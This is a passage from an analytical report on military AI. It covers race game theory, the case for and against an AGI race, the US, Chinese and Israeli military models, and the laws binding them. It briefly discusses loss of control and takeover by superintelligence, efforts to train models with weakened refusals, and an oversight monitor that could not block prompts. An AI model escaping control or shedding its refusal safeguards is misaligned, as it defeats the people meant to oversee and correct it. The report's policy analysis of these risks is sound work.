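At e = 1, haste is better for a state whatever its rival does. Against a cautious rival, haste gives it 0.56 instead of 0.45, and against a hasty one, 0.35 instead of 0.18. The states are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, in which both choose haste and get 0.35, although each would get 0.45 if both were cautious.

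At e = 0.4, a state does best by matching its rival. Caution is better against a cautious rival (0.72 versus 0.668), and haste is better against a hasty one (0.56 versus 0.516). Game theorists call this a trust dilemma or stag hunt. Mutual caution and mutual haste are both stable once they exist. A state that expects its rival to be hasty will therefore choose haste, which gives the rival a reason to do the same.

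The two games need different agreements. In the trust dilemma, neither state wants to cheat on a cautious partner, so an agreement mainly has to reassure each state that the other will be cautious. The reassurance can be imperfect, because with these numbers caution is the better choice for any state that thinks its rival is at least 46% likely to be cautious. Reassurance doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma, where a state that is certain of its rival's caution still gains 0.11 by being hasty. There, the expected penalty for cheating has to exceed the gain, which requires a good chance of detection and a large penalty. Alternatively, an agreement could lower e, for example by promising the loser a share of the benefits. With these numbers, the game becomes a trust dilemma when e falls below about 0.59, and below about 0.19 caution is the better choice even against a hasty rival.

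Reassurance can work only if both states are in the friendlier game. If one has an enmity of 1 and the other 0.4, the first will be hasty whatever the other does, and the second will be hasty too if it knows this. In practice neither government can observe the other's value of e, so a state that would be content with mutual caution may look like one waiting for a chance to cheat.

### The case for racing

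Some people think that a state should race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI at least as capable as the most competent humans in every kind of mental work. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the argument for racing in order to oppose it. The argument is that AGI is feasible soon and that whoever controls it first could dominate everyone else. On this view, a country's security depends on who builds AGI first, and some other state is already trying to or soon will.

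In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to reach AGI first, modelled on the Manhattan Project. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the survival of the free world would be at stake in the race to AGI.

A government that takes the danger seriously might still decide to race. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), which argues against racing, illustrates this with superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all mental tasks. In its example, the US believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control of it, which would threaten human survival. The US also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which would end either in loss of control or in China having a decisive military advantage.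 If the US regards loss of control and a decisive Chinese advantage as equally bad, it will prefer the 10% risk to the 20% one.

States that race can also argue that they are not being reckless. Researchers may need advanced systems to learn how to control such systems, and perhaps to do some of that research for them. If so, slowing down would also delay safety work. There is also reason to doubt that states could cooperate instead. *A theory of international technology regulation* (Rabitz, 2025) argues that uncertainty and the distribution of material capacities among states create a collective action problem severe enough to rule out robust cooperation on novel technologies. A state that accepts this will expect its rivals to race, and haste is the better response to a hasty rival in both versions of the game above.

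### The replies

Katzke and Futerman accept the racers' main assumption, that the first superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and argue that it makes racing irrational. Such an advantage would threaten a rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, giving the rival good reason to sabotage or attack the project before it was finished. Rivals might not attack if they did not understand what was at stake, but then they would not be racing. The leader could try to keep the project secret, but the data centres, energy use and staff would be hard to hide. Rivals might also hold off because they expected to win, but that would mean a race so close that nobody had time for safety. A rival could also steal the leader's model weights and so benefit from the leader's spending.

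If the assumption is true, loss of control is also more likely and more serious. A system would probably have to improve very quickly to leave every other state behind, which would give researchers little time to adapt their methods of control. A system able to defeat the world's armed forces could also defeat its owner's. Even if the system stayed under control, the few people in charge of it would have overwhelming power over their own country, so a democracy that won the race might not remain a democracy.

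Katzke and Futerman conclude that the situation is a trust dilemma. In their table, a state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is more than one in nine, so fairly weak verification would be enough. But the figures are illustrative, and they depend on the disputed assumption that racing alone is worse for a state than both holding back. Someone who thinks a lone winner would be safe and dominant would put racing alone above 10, which would make the game a prisoner's dilemma again.

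Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum try to argue for such payoffs. They start from a table in which racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. They then lower the payoff for both sides racing, because a race would raise several separate risks, including nuclear instability, and because many of the remedies are political and take time. Speed would also hurt technical safety work. If racing doubles the pace of progress, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next arrives.

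Racing alone may be less valuable if a small lead does not bring dominance. A state with today's best AI might be helpless against a rival 15 generations ahead, but able to defend itself against one a single generation ahead. Rivals can also narrow a gap by stealing model weights or training on the leader's outputs.

These two steps are not enough to create a trust dilemma. After them, racing while the rival holds back is worth as much as mutual restraint, and racing is still better if the rival races, so a state never does worse by racing and sometimes does better. The game becomes a trust dilemma only at the last step, where Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 because cooperation would bring benefits of its own, such as joint safety research and a lower risk of military escalation. Their conclusion therefore depends on cooperation being achievable,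 which Rabitz doubts.

Their best point is that a rival's plans depend on what the US does. In the example with the 10% and 20% risks, the US treats the chance that China will build superintelligence as fixed. But China would conclude from a visible American project that it must race, and it might wait if the US held back. If American restraint cut that chance from 20% to 5%, holding back would be the safer choice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that no race to AGI was under way, since governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between countries and many strong models had open weights. The US government has become more closely involved since then, as the NSA's use of Mythos shows, though adapting a company's model falls far short of a national project to build AGI.

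The replies are convincing against the claim that a state should race whatever its rivals do. They are less convincing when a government has good evidence that a rival is already racing, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what it should do if it were certain of this. The economist Kenneth Rogoff would probably take the case against racing further. In *The AI arms race is putting safety last*, written after AI agents hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, Rogoff (2026) says that winning will matter little if the race creates hazards that no country can contain. That follows if the hazards are about as bad as losing, and governments disagree about whether they are.

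The argument that fear of a shared catastrophe will hold rivals back also covers only part of military AI. Katzke and Futerman think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because its military and civilian uses are nearly indistinguishable and both will be widespread. They are hopeful only about superintelligence, where the stakes are extreme and the projects would stand out. A model that finds flaws in a rival's networks, for example, gives its owner a useful but not decisive advantage. An accident with it would probably be survivable, so both sides would have much less fear to hold them back.

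### What the models assume

Each of these models treats a state as a single decision-maker that weighs probabilities. In practice, decisions pass through agencies with their own interests, and the official who approves a hasty test may not be the one held responsible for the result. The models also assume that a state knows roughly how dangerous each choice is. Nobody has measured these risks for frontier AI models, so the percentages in the formulas and the worked game illustrate how incentives interact and are not estimates of how likely a disaster is.

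The formal race models include a trade-off between safety and performance, which is often realistic because testing takes time and staff. But some precautions also make an AI model more useful, as OpenAI claims for its latest cyber model, and rivalry could push states to adopt them. The race models cover only the precautions that slow a project down, and it is unclear what share of all precautions do so.

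The models define a disaster as an accident that harms everyone about equally. This definition fits an engineered pathogen that escapes or an AI that nobody can control. It fits less well when most of the harm falls on outsiders, as in a targeting error, and in those cases the formulas overstate a state's reason for caution. The models also leave out deliberate harm. If a cyber model shuts down an enemy's power grid as ordered, that counts as a success, so a race could count as perfectly safe even if it filled the world with weapons.

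Most of the models also have a single prize and a definite end. Emery-Xu and colleagues take each state's budget as given, leave out spying and negotiation, and assume that both states have already entered the race, though most states have never started a nuclear weapons programme. Military AI so far looks more like a long series of small leads, in which states meet the same rivals repeatedly and can respond in kind to haste or caution. Information about a rival might then do more good than the basic race model suggests, because a state has to see a rival's restraint to reward it.

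## What AI models are armed forces building now?

Far more is public about American military AI than about any other country's, because US companies announce their deals and journalists can sue to obtain copies of the contracts. Most of the known programmes use commercial models without modifying them. Some adapt those models, and very few train a new one.

### The American plan

The Department of War (2026) set out its AI strategy in a memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, dated 9 January. (A 2025 executive order renamed the Department of Defense, though a formal change needs an act of Congress.) Hegseth called military AI a race in which "speed wins", ordered the department to become an "AI-first" force, and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define "alignment". If he meant it in the technical sense, which is how closely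 a model's behaviour matches what people intend, he was telling commanders to accept models that may not do as they are told. He may only have meant agreement among the department's offices.

In the memo, Hegseth named seven projects and wanted a first demonstration of each within six months. Agent Network is to develop AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the steps from finding a target to striking it). Open Arsenal is meant to turn intelligence about enemy technology into weapons within hours. Others cover drone swarms, simulation, deterrence and office work. The memo also refers to special initiatives in a classified annex.

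The plan relies on private companies for the models. Hegseth ordered the department's AI office to get each new model to the forces within 30 days of its public release, and made this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. None of the seven public descriptions mentions training a frontier model from scratch. The department plans to spend heavily on computing, partly through partnerships with companies already building data centres.

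The 30-day target leaves little time for checks. Hegseth listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to rapid use. He also created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

### Commercial models on military networks

The most widely used American system is GenAI.mil, a website where staff can use commercial chatbots for unclassified work. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. On 31 August 2026 the Pentagon added ChatGPT Mil from OpenAI and a government version of Grok (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). All three are cleared for Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's security standard for sensitive but unclassified data.

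The department counted 1.3 million users after five months. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) reports 1.7 million by early July, and the department still gave the figure as "more than 1.7 million" at the end of August. That is over half of its roughly three million staff, but the count includes anyone who has used the site even once.

Most of the work is routine. ChatGPT Mil is for planning, policy, logistics and administration, according to Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026). The Pentagon told Congress that nine writers in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps had used GenAI.mil to produce a full set of exercise orders in six weeks, a job that usually takes a much larger staff six to nine months. Officials at the Pentagon and OpenAI said they did not intend to use GenAI.mil's models for combat.

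Eight companies have separate agreements covering secret networks, according to the Department of War's May 2026 release, *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies*: SpaceX (which now owns the Grok developer xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Their products can run at Impact Level 6, the standard for secret data, and at Impact Level 7, an informal label for the networks with the most closely guarded information. The department said it would put the products to "lawful operational use", including helping with decisions in combat.

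The announcement may have been less significant than it sounded. Some companies were still settling the details of their contracts, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), and the department did not disclose payments or start dates. OpenAI said its agreement was the same one it had announced in March. Amazon and Microsoft had worked on classified networks for years, and it was unclear whether much had changed for them, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026). An unnamed person told Newsmax that one company's agreement called for human oversight of missions in which AI acts with some autonomy.

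Anthropic was missing from the list because of its dispute with the Pentagon over limits on how its models could be used. Its Claude model had been running on secret networks inside Maven, a Palantir system that combines intelligence and helps commanders choose targets. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told Vincent that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work to other companies' models by September, and that the Maven work had moved months earlier. Such a quick switch suggests that the Pentagon had not itself put much effort into retraining Claude, since it would have had to repeat that work on each replacement.

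Britain and France also buy from companies. In 2025 the UK Ministry of Defence gave Google Cloud a £400 million contract for a secure cloud service that can run AI tools on secret data. In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced an agreement to use models from Mistral, a French company, under the supervision of the ministry's defence AI agency. The agreement lets France avoid relying on an American supplier, though it still depends on an outside company.

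### Adapted models

The best evidence of adaptation in the United States comes from contracts that the Pentagon did not publish voluntarily. In July 2025 its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The news site The Intercept later sued for the paperwork and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. Its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to build prototypes for uses including intelligence and "warfighting".

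Under the contracts, the Pentagon could give the companies test data based on military tasks and brief them on its missions and the threats it faces. In return, the companies would brief officials on what their present and future models could do and what risks those models might bring. One stated aim was the "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. That could mean retraining a model for the military, or taking the military's feedback into account when building the next commercial product. The descriptions of work added later might have shown which was meant, but the government blacked them out.

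OpenAI also agreed in February 2026 to place engineers inside the military, including at the commands that run operations, to help staff install and use its system. These engineers could learn what the military wants from a model faster than they would from a written specification, but their presence does not show that they are changing the model's weights.

*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that one of the released documents, an updated version of OpenAI's contract, called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that this was an early draft, that it rejected the wording and that the final contract does not include it. The Pentagon also says the document was a draft. But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and the document was not marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that it was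 the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI.

The final contract is disputed, but OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed the wording. This is good evidence that at least some officials wanted looser refusal training in the model itself, as well as freedom from a company's usage policy. It is not evidence that they have obtained such a model, and OpenAI says its tools still refuse uses that cross its published limits.

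The "military-tuned" models that officials discussed in September were the new chatbots on GenAI.mil. The department and the companies have not said whether they retrained the models' weights or only changed the instructions and settings. OpenAI says it does not use data from GenAI.mil to train its public or commercial models, but that would still allow it to train a separate government version on that data.

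Two of the companies in the May agreements are working on open models, which the Pentagon could use with less cooperation from the developer. Nvidia's Nemotron models are already open, so the Pentagon can inspect and modify them, as TechSpot points out. Reflection also plans open models but had released none when it signed. Michael called open-source models a new effort for the department. Open models would give the Pentagon more control than a contract with OpenAI could, but probably less capability, since the strongest ones still trail the best closed models.

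Of the reported cases, the NSA's use of Mythos comes closest to involving a dangerous adapted model. Engineers reportedly helped adapt Mythos, but their work could have been anything from writing software around the model to retraining it.

### Training on classified data

In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon planned to let companies such as OpenAI and xAI train versions of their models on classified data. Earlier contracts of this kind covered only older image-recognition models and commercially available data, according to The Decoder.

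Nobody has publicly confirmed that this training has begun. Officials intended to start with unclassified data, so they may still be at that stage. They may also have gone further, since they would have little reason to tell the public if they had.

OODA Loop's *The Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data* quotes MIT Technology Review's report, which warned of "unique security risks". One such risk is that a model could reveal secrets to people who aren't cleared to see them. If analysts train a model on reports from a human spy and from satellites, an officer cleared only for the satellite material could ask an innocent question and get an answer that draws on the spy's reports. File permissions do not prevent this, because the secret is no longer in a separate file. The simplest remedy is to train a separate model for each group of readers and let each group use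 only its own. A military that did this would end up with several secret models, each of which few people could examine.

Whether classified data would make a model more dangerous in other ways depends on the data. A model trained on satellite images may only get better at recognising vehicles, which could reduce targeting errors. A model trained on records of successful break-ins to foreign networks could get better at hacking, a skill that companies restrict.

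### China

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, can adapt a good model without the developer's consent, because DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models. Outsiders learn about the PLA's work on adapting models mainly from tenders (public invitations to bid for a contract), patents and academic papers.

Reuters reviewed hundreds of these documents for an investigation published in October 2025. It found a dozen PLA tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek, and one that mentioned Qwen, a rival model from Alibaba. The state-owned arms maker Norinco had shown a DeepSeek-powered vehicle that it said could carry out combat-support tasks on its own. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed their DeepSeek-based system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task they said would take human planners 48 hours.

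A few months earlier, an unnamed US official had told Reuters of a larger number, saying that procurement records of the PLA and related defence organisations referred to DeepSeek more than 150 times, and had accused the company of willingly helping China's military. Reuters could not verify this. The number is also a poor measure of how much the PLA uses DeepSeek, since one project can produce several records, and a supplier may mention a fashionable model to win a contract.

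*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examines Chinese procurement more systematically, covering 2,857 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. The awards show a large and varied market for military AI, but nearly all of them came before DeepSeek's best-known models. In June 2025, the security company Recorded Future judged that the PLA had adapted both foreign and Chinese language models for intelligence work.

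Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers, some of them at the PLA's Academy of Military Science, had adapted Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, into a tool called ChatBIT. They retrained a version with 13 billion weights on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights, so ChatBIT was a small research project, far behind the frontier even then. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the company had no way to prevent it.

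There is firm evidence that PLA organisations want these models and that Chinese researchers are adapting them, but much weaker evidence of what units actually use. A tender shows only that someone wanted to buy a product, and a patent or paper may describe something that never leaves the laboratory. The most sensitive projects would probably not appear in any of these records, so a secret Chinese frontier model is possible. However, the known tenders point towards adapted commercial models, much as in the United States.

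### Models that states train themselves

Israel provides the best-documented case of an intelligence service training its own language model. In March 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's electronic surveillance branch, had trained a model on intercepted Palestinian phone calls and text messages. The unit wanted a tool like a chatbot that could answer questions about the people it was monitoring. The unit's specialists included reservists who normally worked for large technology companies. The model was still in training in the second half of 2024, and it is unclear whether the unit has used it since.

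Unit 8200 had a reason to train its own model even if that model was less capable overall than the best commercial ones. The Arabic in commercial models' training data was mostly written and standard, while the calls the unit intercepted were in spoken dialects. The unit had a vast supply of this speech, which no company could have collected lawfully. The size of the finished model is not public, and the unit may have adapted an existing open model instead of training one from scratch.

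The model is also dangerous in a different way from a system like Mythos. It could wrongly link someone to an armed group, though it probably cannot break into a network or design a pathogen. An analyst who trusted that link might have the person arrested or added to a list of targets. People outside the unit cannot measure how often this happens. A compute threshold would probably miss such a model, since a language tool for one region needs far less compute than a frontier model.

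Public evidence on Russia is thinner and mostly concerns weapons. Ukraine's military intelligence service reported in June 2025 that a Russian attack drone, the V2U, used an Nvidia computing module to find targets on its own. The V2U is an autonomous weapon with a small model on board, and outsiders can infer almost nothing from it about whether Russia is training a large general-purpose model for military use.

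### A shrinking public record

In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". On 13 November the Pentagon renamed the CDAO, the American office responsible for much of this work, the Super Intelligence Office (The Vanguard USA, *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*, 2026). ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports that existing programmes and partnerships continue as before. Cameron Stanley, who runs the office, said its mission was to use "sovereign Super Intelligence" to secure military superiority, but the department has announced no project to build a state-owned model.

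An earlier copy of the CDAO website named at least nine officials, including the directors of Maven and of the department's main data platform. By late November the new site listed only Stanley and his deputy, according to Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*. Spokespersons would not say who was in charge of Maven. An anonymous source told Vincent that several senior posts were empty, so the short list may partly reflect vacancies. The list leaves Congress and the public with fewer people to hold responsible, but it does not show that the office has started a secret project.

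Spending records also have gaps. The Pentagon often buys AI through "other transaction agreements", which fall outside the usual purchasing rules. The journalist Jack Poulson notes that these agreements are exempt from disclosure on USASpending.gov, the government's public spending site, and that the 2025 awards to OpenAI and Anthropic were of this type. He also reports that the administration has begun to end anonymous access to another procurement database. Senator Warren's office complained in its July 2026 *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* that the department had released no meaningful information about the contractual limits on these tools.

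Some programmes stay hidden for years. TechRadar's *The Pentagon has a covert tech sabotage agency*, relaying a report by Politico, describes a Pentagon office that supplies tools for secretly disrupting foreign technology. The Pentagon formed the office by merging two classified programmes active since 2023, and only a few Pentagon records name it. It is not known to build AI models. But a rival that learns of it has another reason to hide its AI projects, because the US would find it harder to sabotage a project it cannot find.

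### How far is this from a separate frontier model?

No public evidence shows that any armed force has trained its own model to the standard of the best commercial ones. The Pentagon's behavior also suggests that it has not. It has signed agreements with eight companies, worries openly about relying on any one of them, and wants their new models within 30 days of release. A department with a comparable model of its own would have less need to hurry, though it might still buy commercial models for routine work or to conceal its own.

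Officials also complain that their tools are worse than the ones they use at home. One told Vincent that they could do as much in 20 minutes with a paid Claude subscription as in four hours on government systems. The official could not connect GenAI.mil to other software or an email inbox, and said it was impossible to build agents there, even though the department counts more than 100,000 custom agents on the site. The official and the department may mean different things by "agent", since a saved set of instructions for a chatbot is much simpler than a program that carries out tasks by itself. The complaint is about an unclassified office tool, so little can be inferred from it about the best secret systems, but it does show how slowly a commercial model can become useful inside a large military.

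Chips and people are probably greater obstacles than money to armed forces training their own leading models. The four contracts from 2025 were together worth up to $800 million, on the scale of what a leading model costs. But US intelligence agencies reportedly lacked enough advanced chips even to run some current models, and training a new one would need many more. Most people who know how to train one work for the AI companies.

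An adapted model is a much smaller step, and some may already exist. DeepSeek's main post-training runs for R1 took about 278 hours, or less than 12 days. A military with similar resources could retrain a new model within Hegseth's 30-day limit, but it would have under three weeks left to prepare data, check security and test the result. It would have to repeat this for each new release. This schedule would favour quick changes, such as weakening refusals, over the slower work of teaching a model a new military skill and testing whether it is reliable.

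Armed forces may have programmes that no public source has reported. The reports on Unit 8200 and the sabotage office came from countries where former officials talk to journalists, and Chinese or Russian projects could stay secret for longer. A large training project would need a data centre, chips and specialists, any of which might attract attention. Outsiders would be much less likely to notice a military making an existing model refuse fewer requests, because a small team could do that on computers the military already owns.

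## Which laws and contracts bind a military's AI models?

A defence ministry that weakened a model's refusals on its own computers would probably not break any of the main laws written for advanced AI. Some of those laws explicitly exempt the armed forces, and others cover only companies or services offered to the public, which excludes a secret military project. Armed forces have their own binding rules, but these mostly govern how they fight, not which models they build. In the United States, the clearest limits on the military's use of a particular model were in a company's contract, and the Pentagon refused to keep them.

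### What civilian laws leave out

Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act excludes AI systems sold, deployed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion covers both modified and unmodified systems, and private contractors as well as ministries. But under the Act's explanatory recitals, the Act still applies to a system sold for both military and civilian purposes, and it begins to apply to a military system if someone uses it for ordinary policing.

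The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its own AI convention for signature in 2024. Under Article 3, "matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." A state also "shall not be required to apply" the convention to national security activities, on the understanding that those activities respect international law and the state's own democratic institutions. The treaty therefore gives intelligence services at least a stated standard to meet, but sets none for armies.

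California's SB 53 covers companies that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. The largest of these companies must publish how they assess catastrophic risks. The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government", and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. A US state cannot regulate federal operations, so the exclusion mainly helps the companies, which do not have to assess risks from the Pentagon's lawful use of their models.

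China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI apply to anyone who uses the technology to provide services to the public in mainland China. They exclude companies and research institutes that develop or use it without offering it to the public. A model that the People's Liberation Army keeps to itself therefore falls outside the measures without needing a military exemption, as a company's unreleased prototype does.

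These gaps would need different fixes. China would have to start regulating the development of AI models. EU legislators could delete the exemption for defence, but the EU's founding treaties leave national security to each member state, so EU law would probably still not cover an intelligence service's model.

### One model, two copies

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and sells it across Europe. It then retrains a copy on secret data and supplies that copy to one member state's defence ministry for defence work only.

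For the commercial model, the company must keep technical documentation, inform the firms that build on it, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Because training the model took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the AI Act also presumes it carries "systemic risk". The company must therefore try to make it misbehave in tests, reduce the serious risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

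The ministry's system is exempt, but the status of the model inside it is less clear. The Act treats a model as one component of a system, and the defence exemption mentions only systems, while the scientific research exemption in the same article covers "AI systems or AI models". A strict reader could therefore argue that the company must still meet the Act's duties for models when it supplies the ministry's copy. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines give this argument some support, because they treat later training by the same company as part of the same model's lifecycle. The ministry would reply that Article 2(3) also protects member states' powers over national security. It would probably win, because otherwise the company would have to report on a secret military model to officials in Brussels.

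| What the company supplies | Position under the EU AI Act |
|---|---|
| The commercial model, on general sale | All the model duties apply |
| The same model, unchanged, which a ministry uses only for defence | The company keeps its duties for the model, but the ministry's use is exempt |
| A retrained copy, only for the ministry | The system is exempt, and the status of the model inside it is arguable |
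| The retrained copy, after the ministry lends it to the police for ordinary crime | The Act applies |

The result hardly changes if the ministry does the retraining. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies another company's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. DeepSeek's main post-training for R1 took about a twentieth of the chip time that V3 needed. A civilian firm that retrained a model on that scale would usually not have those duties either, so deleting the defence exemption would not by itself bring lightly retrained models, the cheapest kind of military model, under the rules.

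The company's safety tests would also be poor evidence about the ministry's copy, because the company tested the model before the secret training, which may have changed its skills and what it refuses to do.

### The laws of war

The law of armed conflict binds every state and applies to any attack, whatever tools the attacker uses. Commanders must aim only at military targets, take feasible precautions to verify them, and call off an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. A commander who strikes a house because a model mislabelled it remains responsible for the strike, but an honest mistake is not always a violation. Whether it is one depends largely on how carefully staff checked the model's answer and whether they knew how often the model was wrong, which is another reason to test models.

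Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, applies before any fighting starts. When a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare, it must determine whether its use would break international law in some or all circumstances. China, Russia, Britain and France are parties to the protocol. The United States and Israel are not, although the US reviews new weapons under its own policies.

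Article 36 is the closest thing international law has to a general check on military development, but it is weak when applied to AI models. Each state reviews its own weapons and does not have to publish the result. It is unclear when a general-purpose model counts as a weapon, means or method of warfare. A model that picks targets for a drone surely counts, and one trained to break into power grids probably does. A model that summarises reports probably does not, even though a commander may use its summaries to choose targets. The review also covers only whether a state could use the weapon lawfully, so a cyber model could pass and still be disastrous if someone stole it.

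Hegseth's target is to field models within 30 days of their public release. If each new model needs its own review, lawyers would have less than a month to complete it.

### American rules on autonomous weapons and national-security AI

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. The January 2023 version was still in force in early 2026, when OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon cited it. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each strike. Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary can waive that review for an urgent military need.

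The directive applies only to weapons, covering their development as well as their use, and it expressly excludes cyberspace capabilities. A model that breaks into foreign networks on its own therefore needs neither of the two high-level reviews that a missile choosing its own targets may need. The directive is also a department policy, not a statute, so the board that Hegseth created to waive non-statutory requirements could apparently waive parts of it. Congress has required the Pentagon to report changes to the directive within 30 days, which makes it harder to repeal quietly.

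President Biden's October 2024 national-security memorandum on AI went further. A framework issued with it prohibited some uses, such as taking humans out of decisions critical to launching nuclear weapons, or tracking people solely because they exercised constitutional rights. For "high-impact" uses, agencies had to assess risks, test the system and monitor it, unless their chief AI officer granted a waiver. Under the memorandum, government bodies were also to test companies' frontier models for dangerous cyber, nuclear, biological and chemical capabilities. This testing came close to a rule on development, but it was voluntary for the companies and designed for commercial models.

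The memorandum's remaining force is doubtful. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that called for it and ordered a review of measures based on that order. The White House did not announce a repeal of the memorandum that year, so it may formally survive. Pentagon policy has since moved in the opposite direction from the memorandum. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, quotes a subsection of Hegseth's January memo whose heading includes the words "Out with Utopian Idealism". The subsection requires an "any lawful use" term in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

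None of these rules limits how capable a military model may be. An agency could train a model to find and exploit software flaws, and it wouldn't have to let outsiders test the model's abilities, stay under a compute limit or tell anyone if the model misbehaved. Treaties forbid some things such a model might help make, including biological weapons, but they don't mention such models.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

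Companies can set limits that the law does not. The hardest test of such limits so far is the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which became public in early 2026.

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security customers. Anthropic's usage policy for this work was looser than its commercial one. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the policy allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. It always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

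Only the contract protected these two limits. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts or shut down a model after delivering it. Claude Gov included a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but the company could not see the scores and the monitor could not block anything. If an official had used Claude for a prohibited purpose, Anthropic would have had to learn of it from someone inside the government.

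In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses", which officials and journalists often phrase as "all lawful purposes". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. From December to early March its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft terms with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief.

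Amodei supported the limit on lethal autonomous warfare because he thought Claude could not yet carry it out reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. On surveillance, he argued that AI allows kinds that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

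On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei and others from Anthropic. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Judge Lin later noted that the two threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats the company as a danger and the other as essential.

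Amodei answered on 26 February that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, allowing six months for departments such as the Pentagon to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next day Michael emailed Amodei about new contract terms, writing that they were "very close".

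### Two statutes and two courts

The Pentagon relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. Section 3252, at issue in California, defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national-security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, at issue in Washington, covers "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product.

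In California, Judge Lin blocked the government's measures in March while the case continued. The government appealed within days, as Axios' *Trump administration appeals Anthropic ruling* (2026) reports. On 27 August, Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic was not an adversary under section 3252, and that the law did not let Hegseth ban contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. By then the government had dropped its early claim that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation, and was arguing instead that the company might tamper with a future version.

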